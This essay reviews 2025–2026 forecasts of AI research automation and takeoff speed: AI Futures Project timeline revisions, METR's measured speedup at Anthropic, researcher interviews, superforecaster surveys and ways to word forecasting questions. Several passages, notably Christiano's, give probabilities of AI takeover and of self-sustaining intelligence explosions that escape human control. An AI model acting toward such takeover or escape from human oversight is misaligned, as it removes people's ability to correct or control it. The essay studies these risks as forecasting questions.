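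Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that, by early 2026, measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. They later revised this to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower progress than that, before counting AI's help, because they thought training compute and research staff would grow more slowly. That expectation is partly an assumption about what companies will be willing to pay for.

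The group's dates have moved in both directions:

- In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes the change mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and less to new evidence.
- In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents were improving faster than expected.
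- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, barely changed their dates but felt somewhat more confident in them.

METR's assessment of Anthropic then prompted a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the assessment to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speedup by November at under 4%. They now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

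The 2027 forecast for the AI researcher assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Companies could meet that condition by carrying on as they are, without the full effort of moving every chip to research. Several of the group's methods also extend recent trends. One extends the growth in how much staff say AI speeds them up, which puts the AI researcher in mid-2028. These trends already reflect the companies' recent decisions about hiring and chips, so extending them assumes that investors will keep paying.

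The group also kept only the simulated futures from its old model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup. Their median date for the AI researcher is February 2027. This result is only as reliable as the old model, which had given such futures a very low probability. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and points out that collective action by laboratories or governments would lengthen the timelines.

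### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or nonprofits. The interviewers asked 14 main questions about how AI might speed up AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what the risks and remedies were.

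Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Participants disagreed about how hard this would be to achieve. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles, such as AI's difficulty in producing original ideas. Participants also disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments, but almost all favoured more transparency.

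The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as a process that, past a certain point, sustains itself without human intervention. Many of the answers were predictions about people, even though this definition sounds purely technical. One professor expected companies to remove humans from research "by all means" once humans became the bottleneck. A researcher at a frontier company thought that if a company kept such systems to itself, the US government would intervene and "the FBI would raid them". These two could agree completely about algorithms and still expect very different takeoffs.

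The study is better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through recommendations and professional contacts. Participants suggested that believers in rapid progress tend to join the companies, and that academics risk ridicule for discussing an intelligence explosion. The interviews took place a year before METR's work at Anthropic, and that work has made it harder to doubt that AI can speed up research at all.

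### Two forecasting studies

In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, to estimate the chance of a threefold acceleration. This meant that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%.

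The question is about actual speed and sets no condition about restraint, so forecasters who expected a pause should have lowered their estimates. It also combines the effects of bigger budgets and better methods, although both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely.

METR then asked for the same probability if AI had surpassed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, at 20.5%, so the groups had apparently disagreed mostly about whether AI would become that capable. But the condition leaves open what people would do with such AI. Someone who answered 20% might have expected a shortage of chips or a government order, and readers can't tell which from the number. The study is only suggestive, because it had just 18 participants, some of whom seem to have understood the terms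 differently.

The institute's larger panel answered a different kind of question in April and May 2026, about whether and when artificial general intelligence would arrive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines this as a commercially available system that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

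These dates are not takeoff speeds, which would require a second milestone and an estimate of the time between the two.

The panel's milestone also depends on a business decision, because the system has to be on sale. If a company built such a system in 2035 and used it only for its own research, takeoff could be well under way before the milestone was met. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view on this, half expected companies to keep research-capable AI systems in-house.

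### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that AI would progress gradually, now thinks it could soon advance very fast. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks for himself. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said that if development continues as fast as possible, the chance of an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he hopes government intervention will make the real risk lower.

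In an interview with Patel a week later (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year "if we do not slow". He put the risk of a takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%, and said it would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. His takeover estimate therefore allows for some restraint, unlike his estimate for superintelligence.

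Christiano also talked about slowing down in two senses. Scott (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, quotes him as seeing "no evidence" that a slowdown will occur in the next four years. He meant that progress was unlikely to slow on its own. Within a week he was urging developers to immediately stop improving their training algorithms. The two statements are compatible because people can stop progress that would otherwise continue.

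Christiano's case for pausing now is based on security. If a developer later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano thinks fixing this would take months, possibly six to twelve. He argues that better security now would give developers more freedom to slow down later. He admits that few people share his view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

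In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Both think either probability is high enough to require a plan.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Christiano and the AI Futures Project publish alarming forecasts partly because they hope to prevent the outcomes they describe. Lifland and colleagues called for a pause in the same post that gave their new forecast dates, and Kokotajlo had testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September. If such a forecast persuades people to act against the outcome, it becomes less accurate.

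Suppose that superintelligence by a certain date is 60% likely without a slowdown and 10% likely with one. Suppose also that the chance of a slowdown equals whatever probability of superintelligence the forecaster publishes. If the forecaster publishes 60%, a slowdown becomes 60% likely, and the true chance of superintelligence falls to

(0.4 × 60%) + (0.6 × 10%) = 30%

Only a forecast of 40% stays accurate after publication. But the two conditional estimates, 60% and 10%, remain correct however the public responds, which is a good reason to publish them separately.

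A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. One startup founder told Field and colleagues AI laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year and have to manage investors' expectations. Investors who believe superintelligence is near may provide money that speeds up its development, and a rival government may respond to the same forecast by speeding up its own work.

### Why a forecast turns out wrong

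Suppose no Superhuman AI Researcher exists by the end of 2027. If companies have carried on as before, its absence counts against the technical model behind the November forecast. If governments imposed a pause in March, the forecast's condition was not met and the technical model remains untested. Smaller restraints are harder to classify. For example, Anthropic's six-week delay to its next AI model is deliberate, but people could disagree about whether it is substantial.

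A forecast can also be too slow because it misjudges either the technology or people's decisions. The AI Futures Project underestimated how much AI would be speeding up progress by November 2026. AI may be more useful for research than the group thought. But Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic suggests that much of the speedup came from extra compute for experiments, which the company chose to provide. Lifland and colleagues looked at several explanations for their error and reached no firm conclusion.

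Some forecasting errors are more clearly technical. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. It solved five of only 15 problems, so the size of the error is uncertain, but the error would be hard to blame on an unexpected law or pause.

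### How to word the question

Small differences in wording can change what an answer means. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report because of a question that asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each of three scenarios for AI progress. If every forecaster is certain that 30% of panelists will choose rapid progress, they will all answer 30%, but this does not mean that rapid progress has a 30% chance of happening.

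A survey could separate technology from decisions by asking three questions about the period between two milestones. The first milestone could be an AI system that can replace every researcher at a leading company, and the second could be one that surpasses the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

- How likely is it that governments or leading developers will deliberately hold back frontier training or AI research for more than three months in total during this period?
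- If they do not, and research spending keeps growing at its recent rate, how many months will the period last?
- If they do, how many months will it last?

The milestones should refer to what systems can do inside a company, so that delaying a release doesn't change the answer. The condition about spending matters because research could slow if investors lose confidence, even if nobody is trying to make AI safer.

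Even these questions don't isolate the technology completely, because people are more likely to intervene when progress is alarmingly fast. Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely if nobody interferes, and expects a pause in 60% of the fast cases and 10% of the slow ones. Among the cases with no pause, the share with a fast takeoff is

(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 31%

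The forecaster would correctly answer 31% if asked what happens if nobody pauses, although the technology alone implies 50%. Researchers could instead ask what would happen if nobody were able to pause, but no future event could show whether the answer was right. It is more practical to keep the first question and also ask how likely a pause would be if early progress were fast and if it were slow. An analyst can then use those two answers to work back from 31% to 50%.
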